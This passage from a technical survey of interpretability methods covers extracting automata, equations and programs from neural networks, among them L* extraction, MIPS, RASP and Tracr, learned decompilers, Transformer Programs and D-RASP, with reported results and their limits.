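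Kolen (1993), in *Fool's Gold*, argued that this procedure can produce an automaton even when the network doesn't implement one. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input, and nearby network states may not meet this condition. Kolen took 1,000 states of a small recurrent network, all within a ball of radius 0.01, and ran the network from each. After seven steps they no longer all gave the same output, and after fifty they had spread across the whole region in which the network operates. Grouping them into one cell would give a single "state" with unpredictable successors, although the network is deterministic, and smaller cells would only delay the problem.

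Kolen's other example is a point that moves round a circle at constant speed. An observer checks at regular intervals whether it is to the right or left of a line, and writes down *r* or *l*. The record consists of runs of *r* followed by runs of *l*, with lengths that differ by at most one. Records from many points at different speeds form a language in which the two runs must match, however long they are. No finite automaton can check that, because it would have to count without limit. If the observer uses three regions instead of two, the language moves up another complexity class. The motion is the same, so the added complexity comes entirely from the observer's choice of regions.

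One response, in Das and Mozer's *A Hybrid Gradient-Descent/Clustering Technique* (1994), was to add a clustering step to training so that discrete states would form as the network learned. This doesn't help people who want to understand a network that has already been trained without it.

A better answer to Kolen is to define states by behaviour, as automata theory does. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) does this with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a given word belongs to the language. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a word on which it fails.

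Suppose a network accepts every string of zeros and ones that doesn't contain 000. L* first checks the empty string, "0" and "1". The network accepts all three, so L* proposes an automaton with one state that accepts everything. The equivalence query returns the counterexample 000. In a common version of the algorithm, L* now adds the endings of the counterexample to its tests and checks what happens when each follows a given beginning:

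| Beginning | Nothing added | Then 0 | Then 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | accept | accept |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject |

The four rows differ, so the automaton needs four states, which record how many zeros the string ends in and whether 000 has occurred. The beginnings "1" and "01" give the same row as the empty string, so they share its state. L* assigns these states without using the activations, separating two beginnings only when the network has given different outputs for the same continuation of both.

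Weiss and colleagues answer membership queries by running the network. Exact equivalence queries are probably intractable, so they use the activations to search for counterexamples. They start by treating the network's whole state space as a single cell, and compare the network's transitions between cells with those of the proposed automaton. When two words lead to the same cell but to different states of the automaton, some ending must distinguish those states, so they add that ending to both words and run the network on the results. If the network and the automaton disagree on either extended word, that word is a counterexample. If they agree on both, the cell was too coarse and the researchers split it. A bad partition can slow the search or end it too early, but it cannot add a false state to the result.

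They trained networks on seven standard test languages, including the one above, and recovered the correct automaton for each in under two seconds. In 36 of 54 further experiments with random automata, the extracted automaton accepted exactly the target language. The older method of dividing each dimension into equal intervals often gave more than 60,000 states on comparable networks and did not finish within 1,000 seconds.

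The method also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100 per cent on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the extraction found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But the extraction never produced a usable automaton for this network. The one it proposed after 178 seconds had 134 states and was close to chance accuracy on the training set. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

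Part of Kolen's objection still holds. L* puts two beginnings in different states only after finding a continuation that distinguishes them, but it may put two in the same state because nobody tried the continuation on which they differ. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, explains that recurrent networks can learn languages that no finite automaton can process, so some networks have no equivalent finite automaton to extract. Weiss and colleagues trained a network on balanced parentheses, which require unlimited counting. Each proposed automaton handled nesting only to a fixed depth, and almost every counterexample raised that depth by one.

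The final automaton is also a behavioural description, specifying which histories the network treats alike but not how its activations represent them. The approach can therefore extend to networks without a recurrent state. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024), for example, applies L* to transformers.

### Equations for parts of a network

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. The number of candidate formulas grows so quickly with the number of variables that the search is rarely practical for a whole network. It can work on a part of the network that has few inputs.

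In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) designed networks with such parts to predict how particles move. One component computed a "message" for each pair of particles, and another used the sum of a particle's messages to predict its acceleration. A penalty during training pushed the network to use only a few numbers per message. The researchers then ran symbolic regression on the message component's recorded inputs and outputs. In simulations with known physics, they recovered the force laws.

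This explains more of the mechanism than a formula for the whole network would, because each equation describes an identified component, and a tester can replace the component with its equation and check whether the predictions hold. But the method depends on an architecture that already separates pairwise forces from their effects. The researchers also extracted a new formula for the concentration of dark matter, which was more accurate than the network on data unlike the training set. That is a good result for a physicist, but it means that the formula and the network compute different things outside the training data.

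### From a recurrent network to Python

MIPS, short for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis, combines automaton extraction with symbolic regression and returns Python code without human help. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) present it in *Opening the AI Black Box*. It works on recurrent networks of the form

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the input at step $i$, $h_i$ the state and $y_i$ the output.

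MIPS first looks for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly, then simplifies its weights. Many sets of weights give the same behaviour. If $f$ is linear, for example, the outputs stay the same when one multiplies the state by any invertible matrix $A$, replaces its update matrix $W$ with $AWA^{-1}$, and adjusts the other weights to match. MIPS chooses an equivalent set with as many zeros and simple values as it can find, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

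Without this simplification, MIPS wrote lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480` for a network that adds the last five numbers in a list. With it, the program stored those five numbers in five variables and added them up.

The next step is to find the discrete values that the states represent. The state vectors that occur on these tasks often form tight clusters or a regular grid, even though a state vector can take any value. Suppose the states are one-dimensional, with values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS would write the states as $1.5k + 0.2$ with $k$ equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. When there are $2^b$ clusters, it can treat them as the possible values of $b$ bits.

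The functions $f$ and $g$ then become finite tables, and MIPS looks for the simplest formula that reproduces each table. For bits, it looks for a short logical formula. For integers, it tries linear regression, then a brute-force search through formulas of up to six symbols.

For a network that adds two binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, which MIPS read as two bits, *a* and *b*. With *c* and *d* as the next digits of the two numbers, starting from the right, the central lines of the program are

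`next_a = b ^ c ^ d`
`next_b = b+c+d>1`

The symbol `^` means "exclusive or", which here gives 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. The program uses the addition method taught in school, with *a* as the digit to write down and *b* as the carry. To add 3 and 1, it starts with the digits 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. The next digits are 1 and 0, so with the carry it writes 0 and carries 1. It then writes the carried 1, which gives 100, the binary form of 4.

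Michaud and colleagues translated this program by hand into Dafny, a language for verified software, and proved that it adds any two ten-digit binary numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program, but in this case one could also check the network by running it on all 1,048,576 possible pairs.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks in the benchmark, where solving meant producing a program with 100 per cent accuracy. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded tasks that their networks could not learn. Success depended heavily on the kind of formula required:

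| Method needed to find the formula | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 18 | 17 |
| Logical formula for bits | 15 | 10 |
| Other symbolic regression | 27 | 5 |
| Outside the method's intended range | 2 | 0 |

They describe two main reasons for failure. Sometimes noise or non-linearity put a few wrong integers in the table. A person could still have seen the pattern, but the search required an exact fit. In other cases, such as tracking the most frequent number so far, the networks stored information in continuous quantities instead of discrete states.

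GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the same tasks, including 19 that MIPS also solved. The language model received a pair of input and output lists, each ten numbers long, and had three attempts to write a matching program. It never saw the network, so its results measure only how well it could guess a rule from examples. The comparison dates from January 2024 and doesn't show what current models can do. Michaud and colleagues say the benchmark could never show that MIPS is better than language models in general.

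MIPS is more likely than the query-based methods to capture how a network computes, because it takes its variables from the network's states. For the logical AND of two bits, a programmer would write `c and d`. The MIPS program in the preprint by Michaud and colleagues keeps two bits of memory and updates one of them with a six-part formula. The formula depends partly on the previous step, although this dependence never affects the answer. The useless memory is presumably a trace of how the network works, which a program written from input-output examples would miss.

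But the programs describe the network only at the level of its state. The smallest network that successfully computed the parity of the last two bits had an output stage 229 neurons wide, which appears in the program as `y = b`. The bit labels also depend partly on MIPS, which tries every way of assigning bit patterns to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Michaud and colleagues judged the programs by their outputs and did not intervene on the networks to test whether the programs correspond to them.

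All these networks were tiny by current standards, with at most 81 numbers in the state. Extraction is harder with transformers because their activations mix many features together. However, *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports results comparable to those of MIPS on the discrete tasks they share, using a transformer designed for extraction.

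## Networks built from a known program

Michaud and colleagues could check whether a MIPS program gave the right outputs, but they had no independent account of how each network worked. Researchers can get such an account by writing a program first and then building a network that carries it out. The program is then the ground truth for how the network works, and the researchers know where the activations store each variable.

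For a trained network, the reference account of its algorithm is itself a research finding and may be wrong. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) cites the example of induction heads, attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the text. Later work showed that the standard account of these heads needed correcting, even for small transformers with attention layers but no MLPs.

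### From three lines of code to weights

Researchers can describe recurrent networks as automata, but transformers had no such counterpart until Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. A RASP program starts from two sequences: `tokens`, which is the input, and `indices`, which lists the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its main operations correspond to parts of a transformer:

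- A map applies the same function at every position, as an MLP does.
- `select` compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition. The resulting table corresponds to an attention pattern.
- `aggregate` averages a sequence over the marked positions, as an attention head does.

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

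Lindner and colleagues use a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx" it gives these values:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions marked by `prevs` | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
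| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Their compiler, Tracr, turns such a program into the weights of a transformer. It first works out which values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited. It then reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable. In this example, 12 of the stream's 14 dimensions hold the input, mostly one for each possible token and one for each possible position, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

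The first line of the program becomes an MLP that works as a lookup table. It reads the dimension for the token "x" and writes 1 or 0 into the `is_x` dimension.

The second and third lines become one attention head. Tracr builds a table with a 1 wherever the second position is no later than the first and a 0 elsewhere, then multiplies it by 100 to get the attention scores. It also gives a score of 50 to a marker token that begins every input. At the position of "c", the tokens "x", "a" and "c" score 100, the final "x" scores 0 and the marker scores 50. The head converts a score $s$ into a weight proportional to $e^s$, so the three selected tokens each get almost exactly 1/3 and the marker gets less than $10^{-21}$. (If `select` had marked nothing, the marker would have had the highest score and received all the weight.) The head then averages `is_x` with these weights and writes the result,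 1/3, into the `frac_prevs` dimension.

RASP can also count the selected tokens, with an operation called `selector_width`. Tracr implements it by giving the marker the same attention score as the selected tokens. If $w$ tokens are selected, the marker's attention weight is $1/(1+w)$, and an MLP recovers $w$ from that weight.

A tester can check any claim about such a network by intervention. For example, changing the `is_x` value of "a" from 0 to 1 should raise the last output from 1/2 to 3/4, because three of the four positions then hold a 1.

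Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for every task in the RASP paper, including sorting and checking parentheses, although they had to rewrite a few. But attention patterns in RASP are all-or-nothing, and the language can't express a component that makes one next word somewhat more likely than another, as many parts of language models do.

### The Transformer Decompiler

A model that learns to translate weights into code needs many networks paired with correct programs, and researchers can't produce enough of these pairs by analyzing networks by hand. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, a blog post by the developer of one such model, cites the modular addition network as almost the only fully described transformer the developer knew of. With Tracr, researchers can generate the pairs automatically.

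*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) used Tracr to compile random RASP programs into transformer weights. The program generator starts with a pool containing only `tokens` and `indices`. It picks one of five RASP functions, fills in the arguments from the pool and adds the result to the pool. After a while it also starts removing variables that a later line has used, until only one is left, which becomes the output. Thurnherr and Riesen discarded programs that Tracr couldn't compile correctly or quickly. They kept about 533,000, each 5 to 12 lines long, along with the compiled weights.

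Each line of code became four tokens, one for the function and three for its possible inputs. Each weight matrix became one token containing all its numbers, padded with zeros to a standard length, and labels for the matrix's layer and role. The compiled networks had between 8 and 42 matrices. The decompiler is an encoder-decoder transformer, a design common in translation. Its encoder processes all the matrices, and its decoder writes the program one token at a time.

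The amount of training data made a large difference. According to the blog post, an early version trained on 50,000 programs reproduced about 15 per cent of programs exactly, and one trained on about 550,000 reproduced 30.6 per cent. More than a month of experiments with other architectures and data encodings had brought no reliable improvement.

Thurnherr and Riesen tested the finished model on 1,000 new programs in two modes. In the first, the decoder receives the correct earlier tokens at every step, even if it predicted them wrongly. In the second, it continues from its own output, as it would have to with an unknown network.

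| Share of outputs | Given the correct earlier tokens | Generating freely |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Compiled without error | 60% | 91% |
| Functionally equivalent to the original | 41% | 73% |

Far more outputs were equivalent than identical, because the same RASP program can be written in several ways. If two lines don't depend on each other, either can come first. Different functions can also agree on every value that occurs. In one case, the only difference was that one program used `abs(x)` and the other used `x if x > 0 else 0`. The variable was a count, which is never negative, so the two functions gave the same results. Tracr turns such functions into tables of the possible values, so both versions should produce the same weights, and no decompiler could recover which one the original contained. Tracr also merges consecutive maps into one,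 which loses more of the original text.

This flexibility probably also explains why free generation gave more working programs. Suppose a program begins with two independent lines, A and B, and the decompiler predicts B first. In the first mode, the decoder receives A as the previous line, so it predicts B again, and the output contains B twice and lacks A. When generating freely, the decoder continues from its own B and writes A.

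The 73 per cent figure measures behavioural equivalence, which the random programs may have made easier to achieve. In a sample of 10,000, about 60 per cent gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, though only about 5 per cent had an exact duplicate. The developer first suspected that many of the equivalent outputs came from trivial programs that return nothing at any position, but then found that the decompiler also recovered more complex behaviour. Thurnherr and Riesen don't report how often guessing a common program would have worked, so it is unclear how much of the 73 per cent depended on reading the weights. The exact matches are better evidence that the decompiler read the weights, though some test programs may have had duplicates in the training data.

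A stricter test would compile each output with Tracr and compare the new weights with the original ones. Programs that differ only in the order of their lines should give the same weights, though possibly arranged differently. A program that reaches the same answers through different intermediate steps should give different weights. This would test mechanistic equivalence directly, which is possible only because a compiler made the networks.

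### Making the weights look trained

Baker (2023) points out in *Inverse Tracr* that a programmer could write an ordinary program to reverse Tracr, because Tracr follows fixed rules, but that such a program would be of little use on any other network. A learned decompiler is therefore worth having only if it can eventually work on weights that no compiler produced.

Compiled weight matrices consist mostly of zeros, and their nonzero entries form regular shapes. For example, the table for `prevs` is a triangle of ones, and a condition that two positions are equal would give a diagonal line. Trained matrices, by contrast, look almost random, and trained networks often store several features in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

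Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing them. They trained a single matrix to project the residual stream into fewer dimensions, leaving the other weights fixed and penalising any change in each layer's output. The "x"-counting network still worked when reduced from 14 dimensions to 6. The compression discarded the dimensions for "a", "b" and "c", which the program doesn't need.

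The result for a sorting program was less reassuring. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The compiled network had used one dimension for each possible destination of a number, while the compressed one apparently stored the destination as a single quantity. Whether it still ran the original program depends on how much detail has to match, as with the clock and the pizza. Compression made the network more realistic, but Lindner and colleagues concluded that the compiler's labels were no longer exact ground truth.

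Baker went further and trained decompilers on compiled networks, compressed networks and networks whose weights all came from gradient descent. These decompilers are meta-models, models that take another network's weights as input.

| Networks to decompile | Networks in the dataset | Tokens correct | Programs with at least 70% of tokens correct | Programs entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | about 900,000 | 73% | 58% | 0.4% |
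| Compressed | 150,000 | 66% | 38% | 0.3% |
| Trained by gradient descent | 71,000 | 60% | 8% | 0.0% |

Baker's 73 per cent is the accuracy for single tokens, while Thurnherr and Riesen's figure is for whole programs. If each token independently had a 73 per cent chance of being right, a 20-token program would be entirely correct about 0.2 per cent of the time. Baker's models also predicted all the tokens at once, without using earlier predictions to make later ones. The results in the last row probably overstate how much the meta-model recovered from the weights, because every line had a fixed layout with padding for unused arguments, which makes some tokens easy to guess.

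The datasets also shrank down the table, and Baker used a smaller decompiler for the last two, so the decline doesn't show how much harder trained weights are to read. The gradient-trained networks were also easier to read than ordinary ones in one respect. They started from random weights, but Baker trained them to reproduce the output of every block in a compiled network, whereas an ordinary network learns only from the final answers and can develop its own intermediate steps.

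*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers with learned weights and known circuits. Its training method, strict interchange intervention training, penalises the network whenever swapping activations between inputs has a different effect from the one a Tracr program predicts. It also penalises any effect that components outside the planned circuit have on the answer. Without this second penalty, the networks failed to implement the planned circuits correctly. On this benchmark, an automated circuit-discovery method called ACDC found the true circuits much more reliably than an older method, Subnetwork Probing.

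TracrBench, another test set, focuses on the programs rather than the weights. Its 121 RASP programs were written for recognisable tasks, so they are closer than random code to what a decompiler would need to explain.

A failure on such networks is hard to interpret. *InterpBench* treats its small models, each with one circuit, as an easy case, and claims that a method that fails on them won't be faithful on advanced language models. Lindner and colleagues also regard compiled networks as a minimum bar, but acknowledge that some methods might rely on features that only real networks have. Such methods could fail on compiled networks and still work on trained ones. Passing is weak evidence either way, because a method may rely on the weights being tidy.

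### Reading weights without writing code

Other meta-models read ordinary trained weights but return a label instead of a program. In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco and colleagues trained one on about 4,000 image classifiers, some of which had a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular pattern in the image. It detected backdoors with over 99 per cent accuracy when the patterns resembled those in training, and had some success with other patterns. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, reports that Langosco and colleagues have also generated RASP code from Tracr networks.

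Atkinson's own experiments show that neuron order can make decompilation difficult, a problem that mostly doesn't show up with compiled weights. Reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, doesn't change what the network does, and a layer of 512 neurons has more than $10^{1000}$ possible orders. Tracr lays out its weights by fixed rules, but training can produce any order, so a decompiler for trained networks has to treat a huge number of different-looking matrices as the same.

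Atkinson trained a meta-model on 60,000 image classifiers, each of which recognised one of 1,000 kinds of object. The meta-model had to name that kind of object from the classifier's roughly 400,000 retrained weights. At first, its top ten guesses included the right answer 47 per cent of the time. After Atkinson added reordered copies of the classifiers to the training data, this rose to 86 per cent, and the first guess was right 71 per cent of the time.

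Atkinson then shuffled the neurons in some classifiers without moving their connections to match. This should destroy a classifier's behaviour while leaving the overall statistics of its weights similar. A meta-model that identified objects from the classifiers' computation should then have failed. But after Atkinson shuffled one layer, the meta-model still did much better than chance, and its accuracy fell further as more layers were shuffled. It evidently relied partly on statistical traces of the training and partly on what the classifier computed. This test would also be worth running on a decompiler, which could likewise learn to associate certain patterns of weights with certain lines of code.

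### The size of the decompiler

Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it can decompile. At that ratio, a decompiler for Llama-3.1-8B would need about eight trillion parameters. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* acknowledges that AI companies are unlikely to build a decompiler far larger and more expensive than the model it explains. *Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability*, a forum post, suggests working on single layers or attention heads instead. That would make the input smaller, but training would still require correct descriptions of those parts, and someone would have to combine the results into an account of the whole network.

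Recent work has also explored methods that avoid the compiler. Huang and colleagues extract RASP programs from ordinarily trained transformers without a trained decompiler. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes the reverse process, writing weights from explanations without RASP or a compiler. This might produce a wider range of networks whose mechanisms are known.

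None of the trained decompilers describes itself. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler could not take its own weights as input, because it accepts at most 2,000 numbers per matrix and its own 512 by 2,048 feed-forward matrices each have more than a million. Enlarging the input would not be enough to train it to describe itself, because its weights came from gradient descent and nobody has a program to use as the correct answer.

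## Extracting programs from ordinary trained transformers

Baker's decompiler recovered no complete programs from networks trained by gradient descent, which is how almost every transformer in use is trained. Researchers have tried two approaches to this problem. One is to restrict a transformer before training so that whatever it learns corresponds to readable code, which makes translation easy but usually makes the network less capable. The other is to train the transformer normally and translate the result, which leaves the network unchanged, but there may be no short program to find.

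### Transformers that can only learn programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, keep apart the pieces of information that overlap in an ordinary transformer's activations. Their residual stream has a separate block for each named variable, such as the token or its position, and each layer appends new blocks instead of adding to the old ones. Most variables take one of *k* possible values, where *k* is small. The components can do only a few things:

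- An attention head reads one variable as its query and another as its key. A table pairs each query value with exactly one key value. The head then copies a variable from the nearest position with the matching key, or from the first position if there is no match.
- Another kind of head counts the matches instead of copying from one of them.
- An MLP reads two variables and returns a new one. If both inputs have *k* values, a table with *k*² entries describes the MLP completely.

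These choices are all-or-nothing, but gradient descent works by small adjustments, so Friedman and colleagues train a probability for each option and gradually make the choices more decisive. At the end of training, they keep the most probable option for each choice, and a fixed procedure converts the result into Python. The program gives exactly the same outputs as the finished network, and each Python function corresponds to one component of the network.

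One of their tasks uses strings of alternating letters and numbers, such as `a1b2b2a`. The model has to give the number that followed the final letter when it appeared earlier in the string, which here is 1. The extracted program uses two heads. One copies each token to the next position, so the position of "1" also holds an "a". The other starts from the final "a", finds a position that holds a copied "a", and returns the token there. This is an induction head. The program was right on every test example.

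Friedman and colleagues also trained programs for seven tasks from the original RASP paper, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. Five scored above 99 per cent. The worst, which had to list tokens in order of frequency, scored 75.7 per cent. Standard transformers did better on most of the tasks, and in the hardest setting, with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, the gap was more than 50 percentage points. Training seems to be the main cause, since for many of these tasks a person could write a perfect program within the restrictions, but gradient descent doesn't find it.

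The restrictions do not always reduce accuracy. On a standard test of finding the names of people, places and organisations in news reports, the Transformer Program had an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a small standard transformer. The F1 score penalises both false alarms and misses.

An exact program can still be hard to understand. One that sorts short lists ran to about 300 lines. One of its attention heads checks for a 1 when filling early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones, because small numbers usually belong near the start of a sorted list. By combining hints like this, the program reaches more than 99 per cent accuracy. A reader can follow each hint without finding anything that resembles a sorting algorithm. Friedman and colleagues suggest reading such complex programs as collections of understandable features.

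### A transformer designed for symbolic regression

Zhang and colleagues designed the Discrete Transformer for extraction. It builds on Transformer Programs but stores ordinary numbers instead of categories. Each attention head copies one number from one position. Small MLPs, usually with two inputs each, do the arithmetic, and the output is a weighted sum of all the stored numbers.

How a head chooses a position is still complicated to calculate, so Zhang and colleagues don't try to write the calculation down. Instead, they record where the head attends on validation data and test two hypotheses. The first is that the head always attends a fixed distance back, in which case its average attention will concentrate on a single offset. The second is that it attends to the largest or smallest value among the last few positions, which they check by finding that value and comparing its position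 with the one the head attends to. Some heads fit neither pattern, but those heads had no effect on the answer on these tasks. Zhang and colleagues then apply symbolic regression to each small MLP. Finally, they work backwards from the output, replacing each stored number with its definition.

One network learned the parity of the last two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Slightly condensed, the extracted program is:

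```
V0 = current bit
V1 = previous bit        # attention head 0
V2 = previous bit        # attention head 1
V3 = 3.57 * (V1 - 0.41) * (V0 - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56*V3 + 0.17*V0 + 0.10*V2 + 0.07*V1
```

Multiplying this out gives almost exactly $x + y - 2xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two bits. The formula gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 otherwise. It is much easier to read than the raw code, but it doesn't show that two heads do the same job. According to the raw code, disabling head 1 should lower the output by 0.10 whenever the previous bit is 1. A reader can't predict this from the formula, because head 1 doesn't appear in it.

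The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Accuracy was only 0.02 on one physics task, and 0.99 on binary addition, where MIPS had been perfect. The method also worked, with small errors, on five tasks involving continuous quantities, which MIPS can't handle. Zhang and colleagues had excluded tasks whose rules their regression tool couldn't express.

The design limits what the network can learn. In a small model, MLPs could learn the parity of the last three bits with three inputs but not with two. Tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input grows.

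The restrictions also affect which algorithm the network learns. The Discrete Transformer normally finds the larger of two numbers by doing arithmetic in an MLP. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, it learned an attention head that picks out the larger number directly. They see this as a useful way to steer the search for algorithms. But it also means a program from a restricted network is weak evidence about how an ordinary transformer does the same task.

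### Translating an ordinary transformer exactly

Huang and colleagues train small GPT-2-style transformers in the usual way, then translate them into a language called Decompiled RASP, or D-RASP. It differs from the original RASP mainly in its attention. RASP's attention is all-or-nothing, while a real attention head uses the softmax function to turn its scores into graded weights. D-RASP includes softmax because the translation would otherwise be an approximation from the start.

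A D-RASP program starts from two variables, `token` and `pos`, and has four main operations. `select` and `aggregate` work as in RASP, except that `select` gives scores and `aggregate` applies softmax to them before averaging. `element_wise_op` corresponds to RASP's map, and `project` turns a variable into scores for the next token.

The translation relies on the residual stream being a sum. Before the first layer, the vector at each position is a token embedding plus a position embedding. An attention head multiplies a query made from one such sum by a key made from another, so the score expands into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a `select` line with its own table. If $E$ is the embedding matrix and $Q$ and $K$ are the head's query and key matrices, the table for the token-with-token term is

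$$A = E^{\top} Q^{\top} K E.$$

This table has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. A reader can look up how strongly "b" attends to "a", whereas the individual entries of the residual stream usually have no clear meaning. The head's output splits in the same way into a part that came from tokens and one that came from positions. Huang and colleagues repeat this for every layer and give each route through the network its own variable.

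Layer normalisation is an obstacle because it divides each vector by a number that depends on the whole vector, so the terms no longer separate. Huang and colleagues replace that number with a constant, which makes the translation exact only for networks whose behaviour doesn't change after the replacement.

The number of routes grows quickly with depth. Huang and colleagues give a formula for the program's length, which produces these figures for networks with four heads per layer:

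| Layers | Variables | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

Each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and the number of `select` lines grows with the square of the number of variables. By the same formula, a program for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, would have more than $10^{32}$ lines.

### Cutting the program down

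Huang and colleagues never write out the full program. They shorten it in stages:

1. They put an adjustable gate on every connection between components. Closing a gate replaces the signal with a constant. Training closes as many gates as it can while keeping the network's predictions close to the original ones.
2. They split the surviving connections into separate routes and prune again, then do the same for the separate terms of each attention score.
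3. Where possible, they split each MLP into functions of one variable.
4. They try to replace each function and table with a named operation from a library. For example, `k==q` means "attend to the same token", and another operation keeps only the largest entry of a vector.
5. They push the entries of any remaining tables towards zero and whole numbers.

They count a decompilation as successful if the program makes the same predictions as the network, at every position that counts, on at least 90 per cent of test inputs. Among the programs that pass, they choose the shortest. The 56-line and 16-million-line programs for finding the most frequent letter in a string both shrank to the same three lines, which measure how often each letter occurs and use those frequencies as the scores.

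Another network had learned sequences of brackets, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one, nested at most four deep. At each position it had to give every symbol that could legally come next. Huang and colleagues recovered this program:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

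The first line has no selector, so it averages over all positions so far and gives the frequency of each symbol, including the marker at the start of every input. The second line applies thresholds to those frequencies. It allows "a" if the frequency of "a" minus that of "b" is less than four times the frequency of the marker, "b" if "a" has been more frequent than "b", and the end of the sequence if the two have been equally frequent. The last two lines turn the results into a yes or no for each symbol.

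The marker occurs exactly once, so the network can use it to compare counts, much as in Tracr. After the marker and `aaaa`, the marker's frequency is 1/5, so the limit, which is four times that frequency, is 4/5. The frequency of "a" minus that of "b" is also 4/5. Because this difference is not below the limit, the network rules out a fifth opening bracket. After the marker and `aab`, the difference is 1/4 and the limit is 1, so both "a" and "b" are legal.

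But the thresholds don't appear in the code. No operation in the library matched the MLP, so Huang and colleagues inferred its rule from its outputs on sample inputs. The second line labels a function that the method did not translate.

This was common. The library supplied 34 per cent of the `select` operations in the published programs, 30 per cent of the `project` operations and only 19 per cent of the MLP operations. The program for copying a string without repeated tokens is one of the few in which every operation has a name. It is an induction head, the same method Friedman and colleagues found in their restricted network.

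### Models that work on longer inputs

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They regard a model as generalising if it still gets at least 90 per cent of the longest inputs right. For the best model on each task, the results were:

| Type of task | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
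| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The contrast also appears within a single task. Two models learned to copy strings that contain no repeated tokens, and both were perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens. A model with two layers and one head per layer was still 99.1 per cent accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens, and the method recovered its program. A model with four layers and four heads per layer got none of those longer inputs right, and the method failed on it.

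Most failures came when Huang and colleagues replaced layer normalisation with constants. These failures show only that the networks depend on normalisation in a way D-RASP can't easily express. Five of the formal-language models were perfect even on the longest inputs but still couldn't be decompiled, and at least one of them probably follows a simple rule.

The unsuccessful models might also have been hard to match only because they behaved erratically on long inputs. Huang and colleagues tested this on six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones, requiring the programs to match them only up to 50 tokens. Three of the six could then be decompiled. For the other three, the match stayed near zero, so their methods were hard to express even on the short inputs they handled well.

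Retraining with different random starting weights gave less clear-cut results. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, none of ten models generalised by the 90 per cent standard, yet the method decompiled two of them. The programs were often the same across runs. Ten models trained to find the most frequent letter had seven different sets of surviving connections, but the method extracted the same program from all ten.

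D-RASP programs are more closely tied to the network's mechanism than programs fitted to its outputs, because each line comes from the weights and most lines correspond to an identified head or MLP. But the 90 per cent test compares only predictions, and a program can pass it while disagreeing with the network on one input in ten. The deleted components may also include backups.

### Python for single attention heads

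Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, extract programs from pretrained language models one attention head at a time. They record where a head attends in short children's stories and give a summary to another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, which writes a Python function that takes a sentence and predicts the head's attention weights. They then show the model the function's best and worst results and let it revise the function once. Doing this for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

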